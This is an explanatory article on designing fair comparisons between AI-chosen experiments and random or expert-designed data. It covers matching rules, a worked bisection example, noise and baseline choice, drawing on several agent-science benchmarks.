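# How to match budgets when comparing AI-chosen experiments with random or expert data

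## What the comparison measures and what has to be held equal

Comparing active with passive data tests how well an AI agent chooses experiments. In the active condition, the agent, now usually a large language model that can send commands to a program and read the replies, decides what to measure and then draws a conclusion. In the passive condition, a learner draws its conclusion from data it had no part in choosing. If the agent's own experiments lead to better conclusions than a passive dataset of equal size, the agent has chosen well. But "equal size" can mean the same number of experiments, the same experimental cost, the same amount of computation or the same information, and which condition does better can depend on which of these is held equal.

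Deciding what to measure is a large part of research, so claims that AI systems can do research rest partly on comparisons of AI-chosen experiments with random or expert data. Developers already deploy agents to do science on their own. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after more than 25,000 agent runs, agents were found to have ignored evidence in 68 percent of the reasoning records, a fault that scoring the outcome alone cannot detect.

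### A world with a known answer

Evaluators can score a final answer only if they know the correct one, and in real laboratories they seldom do. They therefore build a simulated world, a program that has a hidden rule or structure and returns data when an experiment is run. An experiment is one request to this world, with its settings. An observation is one measurement or data row that the world returns, and a single experiment may produce many observations.

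*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) simulates chemical reactions that an enzyme speeds up. The agent sets the temperature and the concentrations of the chemicals, then observes the reaction's initial rate. It must recover the rate law, the equation that links the settings to the rate, without knowing the equation's form or which settings appear in it.

Some experiments in such a world are worth far more than others. Suppose one of the chemicals is an inhibitor, which slows the reaction, and two textbook laws are still in the running:

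competitive inhibition: rate = V·S / (K·(1 + I/J) + S)

non-competitive inhibition: rate = V·S / ((1 + I/J)·(K + S))

S is the concentration of the starting material, I is the concentration of the inhibitor, V is the maximum rate, and K and J are constants. Let V be 10 and K be 5, and let the agent set I equal to J. The two laws then give rates of 0.099 and 0.098 at S = 0.1, and 8.3 and 4.5 at S = 50. If each measurement has 5 percent noise and the constants are known, the agent needs about a hundred repeats at S = 0.1 before the gap between the laws reaches two standard errors, but only one measurement at S = 50.

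### Why a good final answer is not enough

An agent that submits the correct rate law gets the same final score whether it chose informative concentrations, reasoned so well that almost any spread of measurements would have been enough, or guessed a familiar equation and got lucky.

An agent can name the right causes without gathering enough evidence to establish them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built worlds in which the agent must find out which variables act directly on an outcome, and logged the evidence each model gathered. In a comparison of six models, the two weakest gathered enough evidence to settle only 2 and 5 percent of the candidate variables, but they still named exactly the right set in 13 and 33 percent of their runs.

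Agents can earn part of their score without choosing any experiments. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design drones that survive hidden weather and enemy conditions, and gave them a small fleet for test flights. One baseline replaced the agent's test flights with ten random ones and left the language model only the analysis and the final design. Those designs survived 57.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.0 percent for the default design, which used no experiments, and 68.0 percent for the best of thirty full agents. The weaker full agents scored in the same range as the random-flight baseline. The difference between 57.5 and 68.0 doesn't measure the benefit of good experiments, because 57.5 is an average over several models and 68.0 is the result for the single best one.

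A bad final answer is just as ambiguous. In the simulated gene networks of Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, agents had to diagnose a hidden fault. When the cause was an external signal stuck in the "on" position, one particular experiment could tell it apart from a stuck gene, and agents ran that experiment in 36 of 56 sessions. Only one session earned any credit for its diagnosis, and that was half credit. Judged by their answers, these agents look like hopeless experimenters, when in most sessions they had the deciding result in hand. (Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed faults in the environment that affect some of their results, so the exact counts may move.)

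### Two arms, one learner

A fair comparison keeps the learner fixed and changes only the source of the data. The learner is the model or procedure that turns data into a final answer. In the active arm, the agent chooses the experiments, usually after seeing earlier results. In the passive arm, the learner receives data it did not choose.

The simplest version of this comparison is in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 22 worlds with invented laws of motion. The agent places test particles, watches how they move, and proposes a law. In the randomized mode, the program draws the particles' starting conditions from a uniform grid. The agent still sees the trajectories and proposes the law, so a gap between the modes comes from the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones, while open-source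 models did about equally well either way.

That null result is harder to interpret than the positive one. The open models' experiments may have been no better than random, or they may have been somewhat better but the models could not make use of the improvement. Both explanations are possible because Wiemann and colleagues found the open models weak at both designing experiments and drawing conclusions from data.

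One remedy is to take the final inference away from the language model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) let agents choose the starting concentrations for five simulated reactions. A fixed program then fits 20 candidate mechanisms to the accumulated data, and the best-fitting mechanism counts as the answer. Experiments chosen by language models and by automatic design methods therefore go to the same learner. The agent reads the fits after each round before choosing the next reaction, so its reasoning still matters, but only through the experiments it chooses. Three of the ten models beat both automatic baselines, and one fell below both.

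The arms should match in everything else too, including the worlds, instructions, tools and scoring. Chen and colleagues also ran their thirty models in two modes. In one, the model received all available data at once, and in the other it experimented over many turns. Moving to the interactive mode changed survival by between +9.4 and -10.3 points, depending on the model. These changes don't isolate the value of choosing experiments, because the modes also differed in the tools available and in how much structured reasoning they required. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled.

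### Selection skill and inference skill

With the learner fixed, two abilities come apart. Selection skill is how much the choice of experiments improves the final answer, with the learner held fixed. Inference skill is how well the learner uses given data, whoever chose them. As differences between average scores:

selection skill = score(agent's data, learner) − score(passive data, same learner)

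inference skill = score(given data, learner) − score(same data, reference learner)

An agent can be good at reasoning from data and poor at choosing experiments. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 two ready-made datasets of the same size for each of 15 worlds. In one, each experiment changed a single candidate variable and held all the others fixed, and the model found exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 worlds. In the other, the remaining variables were free to respond, which mixes direct with indirect effects, and the model succeeded in 9. The difference came from the quality of the experiments, since the amount of data was the same. The same model did badly when it had to design the experiments itself. Even when it was shown the full causal diagram and asked only for the strength of each effect, it did not run one properly controlled experiment in 15 attempts.

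Across all their scored runs, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 percent of errors to gathering evidence and few to interpreting it. Part of this imbalance comes from how errors are classified. An agent that never tests a variable has no evidence about it to misread, so the error always counts as a failure to gather evidence, however poor the agent's inference might have been.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) measures both skills on the same pair of agents with a hand-off. One agent plays the opening rounds of a game, and another inherits the record of those rounds and plays the rest. Swapping only the first agent measures selection, and swapping only the second measures inference. In the paper's number-guessing game, the targets lie between 1 and 1,000 but keep coming from a small hidden set, so a player who notices the repeats can stop searching from scratch. The paper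 compares a model trained on whole sequences of related games with one trained on single games. Compared with the single-game model, the sequence-trained model raised later rewards by 0.7 to 17.4 percent when it gathered the record and by 13.0 to 30.1 percent when it used the record.

With a hand-off after six of the ten games, the better gatherer's advantage was 2.9 percent when the sequence-trained model used the record and 16.9 percent when the other model did, even though the records came from the same two gatherers in both cases. Selection skill is therefore always relative to some learner, and a report that gives the gap without naming the learner is incomplete.

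### Passive data, matching rules and the question behind them

The passive arm can use three kinds of data. Random data come from settings chosen at random from the allowed range. Expert-designed data come from settings that a person or an established design method chose to be informative. Replayed data are the exact record of one learner's experiments, which the evaluator gives to another learner.

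Psychologists call replay a yoked control. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) is modeled on animal experiments in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has its own version of this control. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), a passive agent trains on the data that an active agent collected.

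For any kind of passive data, the evaluator has to decide how much to supply. A matching rule specifies which quantity is held equal between the arms.

- Matching by number gives both arms the same count of experiments.
- Matching by experimental cost gives both arms the same budget for running experiments, so that an arm with cheap experiments may run more of them.
- Matching by compute gives both arms the same amount of computing work, including what the agent spends on deciding what to try next.
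- Matching by information gives both arms data that reduce uncertainty about the hidden truth by the same amount.

Matching information requires a way to measure it. The usual candidate is expected information gain, the average amount, in bits, by which an experiment reduces uncertainty about the hidden truth. Some evaluators use it to grade experiments directly. BoxingGym, a set of ten simulated scientific environments, scores agents' choices this way, according to the survey of such benchmarks in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026).

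Which matching rule to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer may want to know whether the agent can tell which experiments are informative. The head of a laboratory cares about reagents and instrument time, and whoever pays for the model wants to know whether the benefit of its deliberation justifies the cost. A psychologist of learning might ask whether the act of choosing helps a learner beyond the data it brings in.

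| Question | Quantity to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Does the agent pick informative experiments? | Number of experiments |
| Does the agent save laboratory money? | Experimental cost |
| Is the agent worth its computing bill? | Compute |
| Does choosing help a learner beyond the data obtained? | Information, in the strictest case by replaying the identical data |

The randomized mode of *DiscoverPhysics* gives both arms the same number of experimental rounds. The advantage of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in this mode is therefore evidence about how informative their experiments were, but it doesn't show whether the models would save a laboratory money.

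## A worked example: one search problem under four matching rules

A search for a single hidden number is simple enough to work out exactly under every matching rule. Suppose a dye changes colour above some threshold concentration, which is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment tests one concentration, x, and shows without error whether x is above or below the threshold.

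All arms use the same learner. It keeps the interval between the highest concentration that tested "below" and the lowest that tested "above", with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. The score is the expected width of this interval, and lower is better. No other learner could extract more from the same data, because the interval contains all their information about the threshold.

### Three ways to place the experiments

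The agent bisects, always testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the threshold is 0.3, the agent tests 0.5 and gets "above", then 0.25 and gets "below", then 0.375 and gets "above". After three experiments it knows the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Either answer halves the interval, so n experiments leave a width of 1/2^n, and seven leave 1/128, or about 0.0078.

No strategy can do better with seven experiments. Seven two-way answers have at most 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so they can divide the scale into at most 128 intervals. The threshold falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the remaining width is then L, so the expected width is the sum of the squared lengths. Since the lengths add up to 1, this sum is smallest with 128 equal intervals, which give an expected width of 1/128.

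An expert who has to fix all n settings in advance can divide the scale into only n + 1 intervals. Equal lengths are again best, so the expert tests an even grid at 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1) and so on. This leaves an interval of width 1/(n+1), or 1/8 for seven experiments.

For random data, we can treat the threshold as one more random point. The n settings and the threshold are then n + 1 independent random points that cut the scale into n + 2 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has an average length of 1/(n+2). The interval around the threshold is made up of the piece on each side of it, so its average width is 2/(n+2). With seven random experiments, that is 2/9, or about 0.22. For large n, the average width is about twice the grid's, because random settings leave some wide gaps and the threshold is more likely to fall into a wide gap than a narrow one.

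### The same number of experiments

With seven experiments in each arm, the agent's interval is 16 times narrower than the grid's and 28 times narrower than the average interval from random data. The grid is the best design anyone can fix in advance, so the factor of 16 comes entirely from seeing each answer before choosing the next experiment.

That factor depends on how precise the answer has to be. To reach a width of ε, the three methods need the following numbers of experiments:

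bisection: log2(1/ε)

even grid: 1/ε − 1

random data: 2/ε − 2

Reaching a width of 1/128 takes 7 experiments for the agent, 127 for the grid and 254 for random data. Reaching a width of about one millionth (1/2^20) takes 20, about a million and about two million, respectively.

This gap between logarithmic and linear growth is the standard argument for active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses its own data. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts from the same threshold problem, and Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, still use it as the classical case of an exponential improvement. Both papers count labels, which correspond to experiments here, and neither result accounts for the resources needed to run an experiment or to choose one.

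### The same experimental cost

Suppose that the laboratory pays a setup price s for each round of testing, such as preparing a plate, and that each measurement on the plate costs 1. The agent needs the result of one test before it can choose the next, so it pays for seven rounds. Passive data need no intermediate results and fit into a single round. Equal spending means

7s + 7 = s + n, so n = 6s + 7.

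If setup is free, both arms get seven measurements and the agent wins as before. At s = 20 the agent spends 147. For the same money, the passive arm gets one round of 127 measurements, which on an even grid leaves exactly 1/128. A setup price of 20 is therefore the break-even price against the grid, where both arms do equally well for the same total spending. Random data need 254 measurements to match the agent. They are still just behind at s = 41, where they get 253, and ahead from s = 42, where they get 259.

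These break-even prices are for seven bisections and change quickly with the number of bisections. Against the grid, an agent that makes three bisections breaks even at a setup price of 2, and one that makes twenty breaks even at about 55,000. One large batch may therefore be best for a laboratory that needs only a rough answer, but even an expensive setup is worth paying for many times when the answer must be very precise.

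The tie at s = 20 also depends on the agent taking one measurement per round, which is a poor plan when each round uses so much of the budget. The same budget of 147 would cover two rounds and 107 measurements. The agent could spread 53 measurements evenly over the whole scale, then the other 54 evenly over the remaining interval. The final interval would have a width of 1/(54 × 55), or 1/2,970, about 23 times narrower than the grid's. If an evaluator allows only one experiment per round and also counts each round against the budget, the rules cause part of the agent's loss.

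### The same compute

Now let the scarce resource be computation. Each experiment takes one unit, and each decision about where to test next takes as much computation as d experiments. Passive data need no decisions. The agent makes seven decisions and runs seven experiments, so equal compute gives the passive arm

n = 7(1 + d).

The grid ties when this reaches 127 (d is about 17), and random data tie when it reaches 254 (d is about 35).

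In a simulated world, a language model can easily exceed both figures. The simulator only has to compare two numbers to return a result, whereas the model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it names a concentration. A short bisection program would choose the same seven concentrations with d close to zero. Under this rule, the same experiments can therefore win or lose depending on what chose them, so a loss is not evidence of how informative they were.

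### The same information

Before any experiment, the threshold could be anywhere on a scale of length 1. Each halving of the interval that contains it gives one bit of information, so data that narrow the interval to width w give log2(1/w) bits. For example, seven bisections give exactly 7 bits.

Random experiments yield less and less as they accumulate. A new random setting is informative only if it falls inside the interval that is still open. After k experiments, this interval has an average width of 2/(k+2), which is also the chance that the next setting lands in it. A setting that does land there splits the interval at a random place, which is worth 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, on average. The next experiment therefore brings 1/((k+2) ln 2) bits on average: 0.72 for the first experiment, 0.18 for the seventh and 0.014 for the hundredth. Adding up the first n gives

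(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n+1)) / ln 2 = (H(n+1) − 1) / ln 2 bits,

where H(n+1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n+1). The same expression follows from a general formula for the average entropy of a randomly divided whole, which Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, use for a different purpose.

Seven random experiments give 2.5 bits on average, and it takes about 194 to give 7 bits. Those 194 leave an interval with an average width of 0.010, compared with 0.0078 for the agent. An even grid of 127 experiments gives exactly 7 bits and leaves the same interval as the agent, because the grid includes all seven of the agent's test points. The agent could have predicted the other 120 answers from its own seven.

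The arms score nearly the same under this rule because the quantity held equal is almost the score itself. Fixing the number of bits also fixes the typical width, which leaves little for the choice of experiments to improve. The agent's skill shows up instead in the number of experiments each arm needed (7, 127 and 194).

Random data remain slightly behind because the bit count uses the average logarithm of the width, while the score uses the average width itself. Suppose one random dataset leaves an interval of width 1/64 and another leaves 1/256. They provide 6 and 8 bits, an average of 7, and their average width is 0.0098. Bisection always leaves the same width, which at 7 bits is 1/128, or about 0.0078. The random average is higher because the wide interval raises it by more than the narrow one lowers it. As experiments are added, the average width for random data settles at about 31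 percent above bisection's at the same number of bits.

In the table below, the agent always makes seven bisections and leaves a width of 0.0078.

| Matching rule | Passive experiments | Width left by even grid | Width left by random data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 0.125 | 0.22 | Agent far ahead of both |
| Cost, setup price 20 | 127 | 0.0078 | 0.0155 | Grid ties, random data behind |
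| Cost, setup price 42 | 259 | 0.0038 | 0.0077 | Both ahead of the agent |
| Compute, decision price 17 | 126 | 0.0079 | 0.0156 | Grid about level, random data behind |
| Compute, decision price 35 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 | Grid ahead, random data about level |
| Information, 7 bits | 127 (grid), about 194 (random) | 0.0078 | 0.010 | Grid ties, random data slightly behind |

### What noise does to bisection

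Plain bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all seven are right in only 48 percent of runs. In the other runs, the agent discards the part of the scale that contains the threshold and ends up with an interval in the wrong place. That interval is still 1/128 wide, so when answers are noisy, the evaluator has to score the distance between the agent's estimate and the true threshold rather than the interval's width.

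The agent could repeat each test five times and take the majority answer. This raises the chance of ending in the right interval to 94 percent but takes 35 experiments. Probabilistic bisection uses experiments more efficiently. As *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2006) describes it, the learner keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold and always tests the median. If the test at 0.5 comes back "above" and answers are wrong 10 percent of the time, the learner multiplies the probability of every position below 0.5 by 1.8 and above it by 0.2. The new median is 0.28, so the next test is slightly to the right of where plain bisection would put it. The learner never rules out any part of the scale completely, so later answers can correct an early error.

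With a fixed error rate, noise increases the number of experiments moderately. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) shows that the number of experiments in a long search is close to the number of bits sought divided by the most bits that one noisy answer can convey. At an error rate of 10 percent, an answer conveys at most 0.53 bits, so 7 bits take about 13 experiments, plus some extra to reach the required confidence. In the paper's simulations with a billion possible positions, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples as the paper's own method, which builds on probabilistic bisection.

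Castro and Nowak show that the error of a close variant of probabilistic bisection still falls exponentially with the number of experiments, n, while the error with passive data falls only as 1/n. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* (2026) proves exponential convergence for the original algorithm, which practitioners had long used without such a guarantee.

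Noise that grows towards the threshold does much more damage. Gretta and Price give the example of the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Far below that dose nearly every animal survives and far above it nearly every animal dies, but near it each result is close to a coin flip. Bisection leads the agent to measure near that dose. In *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) repeat the measurement at each chosen point until it is clear which side the threshold is on. The error then falls exponentially with the number of points visited but not with the number of measurements, because the number of repeats needed grows without limit near the threshold. An evaluator who counted each chosen point as one experiment would wrongly report an exponential advantage for the agent.

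Castro and Nowak show that when the probability of an "above" answer crosses one half linearly, the best possible error rates are 1/n for active data and 1/n^(2/3) for passive data. Here the error is the extra share of points that the learner misclassifies, not the width of an interval. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 chosen experiments or 1,000 passive ones. That saving is still worthwhile, but a setup price or a decision price can cancel it far sooner than in the noiseless case. The two rates converge as the response around the threshold gets flatter.

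Even where exponential gains are possible, an agent doesn't get them just by reacting to each result. *The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (Yu, Banerjee and Ritov, 2025) compares two adaptive methods for finding the point at which a noisy response crosses a target. The Robbins-Monro procedure moves its setting up or down after every response, in steps that get smaller. If the response jumps at the crossing point, this procedure converges only as 1/n, while the paper's bisection method converges exponentially. Robbins-Monro is fully active, yet it converges at the rate Castro and Nowak give for passive data.

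### A search in which choosing hardly helps

In some problems, even a perfect experimenter gains almost nothing by choosing its experiments. Dasgupta's standard example replaces the threshold with a short interval, where the answer is "yes" inside it and "no" everywhere else. Take 128 equal cells, exactly one of which answers "yes". Identifying the cell again requires 7 bits, but a "no" now rules out one cell instead of half the scale, and the first experiment yields 0.066 bits on average instead of 1. After seven experiments, an ideal agent has found the cell in 5.5 percent of runs. An expert who tests seven different cells does equally well, and random choice with possible repeats succeeds in 5.3 percent. Any learner needs a number of experiments proportional to 1/ε to find an interval that covers a share ε of the scale, however it chooses them.

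A tie in such a world is not evidence that the agent chose badly. To draw that conclusion, an evaluator has to know that a good strategy would have gained something there. The worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* don't explain why some open-source models did no better with their own experiments, since two stronger models gained from choosing in the same worlds.

The gain from choosing experiments can also depend on which experiments the agent may request. Wang and Dughmi compare a learner that picks from a fixed list of points with one that may test any point. If the hidden rule is a straight line dividing a plane into two regions, the learner with the list needs a number of experiments proportional to 1/ε in the worst case, while the other needs only about log(1/ε). Restricting the agent to a fixed list can therefore remove an advantage it would otherwise have. The short interval is hard for both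 learners, so it is the safer example of a problem with no gain when the agent can choose any settings.

Dasgupta's analysis assumes that some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, studies the case where none does and proves that choosing which examples to label still always helps to some degree. The leading term in the number of labels needed is smaller than for passive learning by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule.

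The learner also does better in the interval example if it doesn't have to prove its answer. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, separate finding a good answer from verifying it. Suppose the hidden interval covers a quarter of the scale. Random tests hit it after about four attempts, and two bisections, one towards each end, then locate its edges to within ε in on the order of log(1/ε) further experiments. If there is no interval, a learner that answers "none" by default is right from the start, but it needs about 1/ε experiments to confirm that no interval wider than ε lies between its test points. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can therefore show a large advantage for the agent, even when a benchmark that also requires a justified error bound shows none in the same world.

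## Choosing the passive dataset: random, space-filling or expert

The conditions of the threshold search were favourable to random data because the settings covered exactly the range in which the threshold could lie, with no part more likely than another. In a real comparison, the evaluator has to choose that range and decide whether the passive data should be random at all. These choices come before any budget is set and can affect the result more than the budget does.

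### Random settings need a range and a scale

Suppose the dye's threshold can lie anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000 units, and each factor of ten is equally likely to contain it. The range spans six factors of ten, or decades. Seven bisections on a logarithmic scale leave an interval of 6/128 decades, or 0.047 decades, so its top is 11 percent above its bottom.

With a uniform draw, every concentration is equally likely, so about 90 percent of the settings land between 100 and 1,000, and only one in a thousand lands below 1. A log-uniform draw makes every decade equally likely. The table shows the average width, in decades, that each kind of random data leaves. It also includes a log-uniform draw from a range that starts too high.

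| Random settings | 7 experiments | 254 experiments | 10,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Uniform, 0.001 to 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

About 1,200 uniform settings are needed to match seven log-uniform ones. The range that starts at 1 is even worse. Half of all thresholds lie below 1, where no setting lands, so the average width can't fall below 1.5 decades however much data the passive arm gets. An evaluator who used this range would find that seven AI-chosen experiments beat a million random ones, and might credit the agent's skill for a result that is mostly due to the choice of range.

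Some published datasets have covered ranges too narrow to distinguish competing laws. In symbolic regression, a program searches for the equation behind a table of numbers. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) found that a standard collection of 120 physics equations sampled most variables uniformly between 1 and 5, including the speed of light. They point out that data from such narrow ranges cannot separate the Lorentz transformation of relativity from the older Galilean one. Their replacement fixes physical constants and takes each variable's range from a typical experiment. It samples most variables log-uniformly over about two orders of magnitude, and angles uniformly.

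The evaluator must also choose whether to draw random settings from the whole space or only its plausible part. If general chemistry knowledge correctly narrows the threshold to between 0.01 and 0.1, seven random settings in that decade leave 0.22 decades of uncertainty, a sixth of what they leave over the full range. An agent with this knowledge can beat full-range random data without adapting to any results. Running the random arm over both ranges shows how much of the agent's lead comes from knowing where to look. If the instructions give the agent a plausible range, the random settings should come from that range too.

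Some "random baselines" contain no random data. The one in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) submits randomly drawn causal diagrams without using any measurements. Its score fell from 23.6 to 16.9 percent when the hidden diagrams had fewer arrows. An agent that beats this baseline has done better than guessing the diagram, but the experiments it chose may still be no better than random ones.

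### Space-filling and expert designs

Random data are a weak baseline. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) compares an agent with random choice in a search for the best well on a laboratory plate, at nine budgets from 1 to 28 measurements. A random order reaches the best well at measurement 14.5 on average, which implies that the plate has 28 wells. Random choice therefore has a 29 percent chance of finding the best well within 8 measurements. At 28 measurements, every method has covered the whole plate, so all methods must tie. The paper calls random selection a simple reference, not a fair baseline against informed strategies.

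A space-filling design spreads the settings so that no large region stays empty. With a single setting, this is the even grid of the threshold search. With several settings, a full grid soon requires too many experiments. In the simulated greenhouses of *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), an experiment grows one crop under six climate settings. Two levels per setting already make 64 combinations, and a campaign allows at most 16 crops. Placing 16 crops as far apart as possible still leaves most of the space empty, and it samples hopeless climates as densely as promising ones.

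Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed expert design for their causal worlds that screens the variables with observations that use little of the budget, then runs one controlled test on every candidate. At the benchmark's default budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model on one set of 15 worlds, found them every time. This is effectively a tie, but the fixed design left almost no room for improvement. With a fifth of the budget, the design succeeded in only 60 of 300 trials, so a comparison at that budget could show whether adapting to results helps.

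An agent that beats random data has shown some skill, but that skill may just be knowledge of the subject. If it also beats a good fixed design, it has probably gained from adapting to its results, because the design already draws on an expert's knowledge of the subject. However, the agent may simply know more than the expert. To check this, researchers can have the same agent choose all its experiments before it sees any results and use those experiments as the passive arm, so that both arms draw on the same knowledge.

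Evaluators can also fix only part of the choice. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) replays recorded experiments on recommender systems to compare a fixed rotation through experiment types with agents that choose both the type and the candidate. When the rotation set the type and the agent picked only the candidate, results remained competitive. Much of the benefit in this study may therefore come from picking good candidates, while choosing the next type adds little.

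### Autonomous Science Bench

Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, tested many passive designs on the same problems. They built six campaigns from published laboratory data. In each, the agent starts with some measurements that don't count against its budget, then orders batches of designs from a fixed pool over three or four rounds. It receives the recorded results, except in the propylene campaign, where a model from the original study supplies the results. The agent can't change the number of rounds or the batch size, or measure a design twice.

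| Campaign | What the agent orders | Rounds × batch | Pool | Share of pool | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | Enzyme variants | 4 × 96 | 20,000 | 1.9% | 10 hours |
| Biosensor | Variants of a lead-sensing protein | 3 × 10 | 677 | 4.4% | 8 hours |
| Propylene | Copper alloys | 3 × 20 | 736 | 8.2% | 10 hours |
| Suzuki | Reaction conditions | 4 × 48 | 2,764 | 6.9% | 10 hours |
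| Oxygen evolution | Metal oxides | 4 × 48 | 3,419 | 5.6% | 12 hours |
| Coercivity | Magnetic alloys | 4 × 16 | 604 | 10.6% | 8 hours |

To pass a campaign, the agent must reach both a discovery mark and a learning mark. The discovery mark depends on the designs the agent measured, usually on how many counted as hits. For the learning mark, the agent submits a program that ranks designs it could not choose to measure, and the program scores higher the nearer it places the best ones to the top. Only the discovery mark isolates the choice of experiments, because the learning mark also depends on how well the agent builds its model. The baselines use their own models, so the learner is not the same in every arm.

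In the propylene campaign, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of passive arm. Only 14 of the 736 alloys are hits, so 60 random orders find about one. A textbook ranking of the added metals finds about two, and ordering the most dilute alloys finds about four. The original study's own adaptive method finds about five. The pass mark is seven, and Wen and Liu's reference strategy finds eight. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 found three, well above random choice but fewer than ordering the most dilute alloys, a rule that doesn't use any experimental results.

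Space-filling can do worse than random choice. In the biosensor campaign, only 18 of the 49 positions that the agent may alter contain any hits. Spreading 30 orders for coverage found no hits, and random choice found 3. The reference found 24 by screening common substitutions and then following up the good ones.

Wen and Liu set the pass marks by simulating random, space-filling and other static selection rules, adaptive optimisers, and models that make predictions without ordering anything. Static rules had to fail in at least 90 percent of the simulated repeats, while adaptive methods were allowed to pass. The reference had to pass in at least half, and it passed in 26 of 30 repeats for nuclease but only 6 of 12 for oxygen evolution. In the coercivity campaign, they raised the discovery mark from 50 to 60 percent of a perfect score because the best static rule would have passed at 50.

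An agent that passes has therefore done something the tested static rules rarely do. But Wen and Liu chose the pass marks, and in part the data, to make those rules fail, so their failure is not evidence that static designs are weak in general. When they built the Suzuki campaign around three other sets of free measurements, a static rule or a model with no new data did about as well as the reference.

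The best strategy also depends on which score is used. Each of the four strategies in the table passes on only one of the two scores. Each score is divided by its pass mark, so 1.00 is a pass.

| Campaign | Strategy | Discovery | Learning | Reference: discovery | Reference: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensor | Order the catalogue's longest combinations, ignore results | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
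| Suzuki | Measure the 192 conditions known to be best | 2.28 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Propylene | The original study's adaptive method | 0.57 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Coercivity | Spread orders over the iron-poor region | 0.54 | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.27 |

The Suzuki strategy looks up the answers before choosing conditions, and its discovery score is almost twice the reference's. Yet a model fitted to those 192 excellent conditions ranks new ones worse than the reference's model does, presumably because its training data include hardly any bad conditions. By contrast, spreading orders over the iron-poor alloys produces a good enough model but finds too few of the best alloys. A space-filling design is likely to be a strong baseline if an evaluator scores only the model, but a weak one if the evaluator counts only hits.

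Which agent looks like the better scientist also depends on the mark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the learning mark in 11 of its 18 trials and the discovery mark in 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached them in 6 and 11, respectively. Across 180 trials by ten combinations of model and software, 51 passed both marks. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing both in 72 percent of its trials. Even in the trials that failed, agents were choosing hits 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection by the second round, so nearly every agent would have looked competent if random data had been the only baseline.

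### The unseen budget behind expert data

A count of experiments omits the work that went into choosing them. An expert may have spent days on a design, drawn on earlier experiments, or read a paper that reports where good results were found. In the coercivity campaign, choosing the 64 alloys nearest to a composition known from the literature finds 39 of the 60 best in the pool, while random choice would find about 6. The count of 64 excludes the experiments other people ran to identify that composition.

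Ding and Feng disclose such an imbalance. Their main baseline is an optimiser that starts from a standard grower's setting and uses a statistical model fitted to 788 simulated crops, as many as 49 full campaigns would allow. The language models received neither the setting nor the fitted model. The baseline's final climate policy earned 33.62 euros per square metre on average, while the three language models' policies earned between 28.02 and 29.62. The grower's setting earned 29.34 without any experiments.

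The head start explains part of that gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished 5.60 euros behind the baseline, but its proposal before any experiment was already 3.98 euros worse than the grower's setting. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the poorer start accounts for only 0.99 euros of a 3.99 euro gap. The rest arose during the search, when the baseline was still using its fitted model. Ding and Feng had first planned to use a plain optimiser without this knowledge, but replaced it after it finished 7.30 euros below the grower's setting on eight pilot sites. The language models would probably have beaten it easily.

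An evaluator can price part of the unseen budget:

full cost of the expert arm = n·c + (p·c + h·w) / m

Here n is the number of experiments in the design, c is the price of one, p is the number of earlier experiments behind the design, h is the expert's hours, w is the hourly wage, and m is the number of problems that share the design. Take 20 experiments at $5 each, 100 earlier experiments, and 10 hours at $60. For a single problem the expert arm costs $1,200, of which the 20 experiments make up $100. If the same design serves 50 problems, the cost per problem falls to $122. A standard design from a textbook is therefore cheap, and one made to order for the comparison is not. (An expert's labels or measurements may also cost more apiece than a non-expert's, which raises c itself.)

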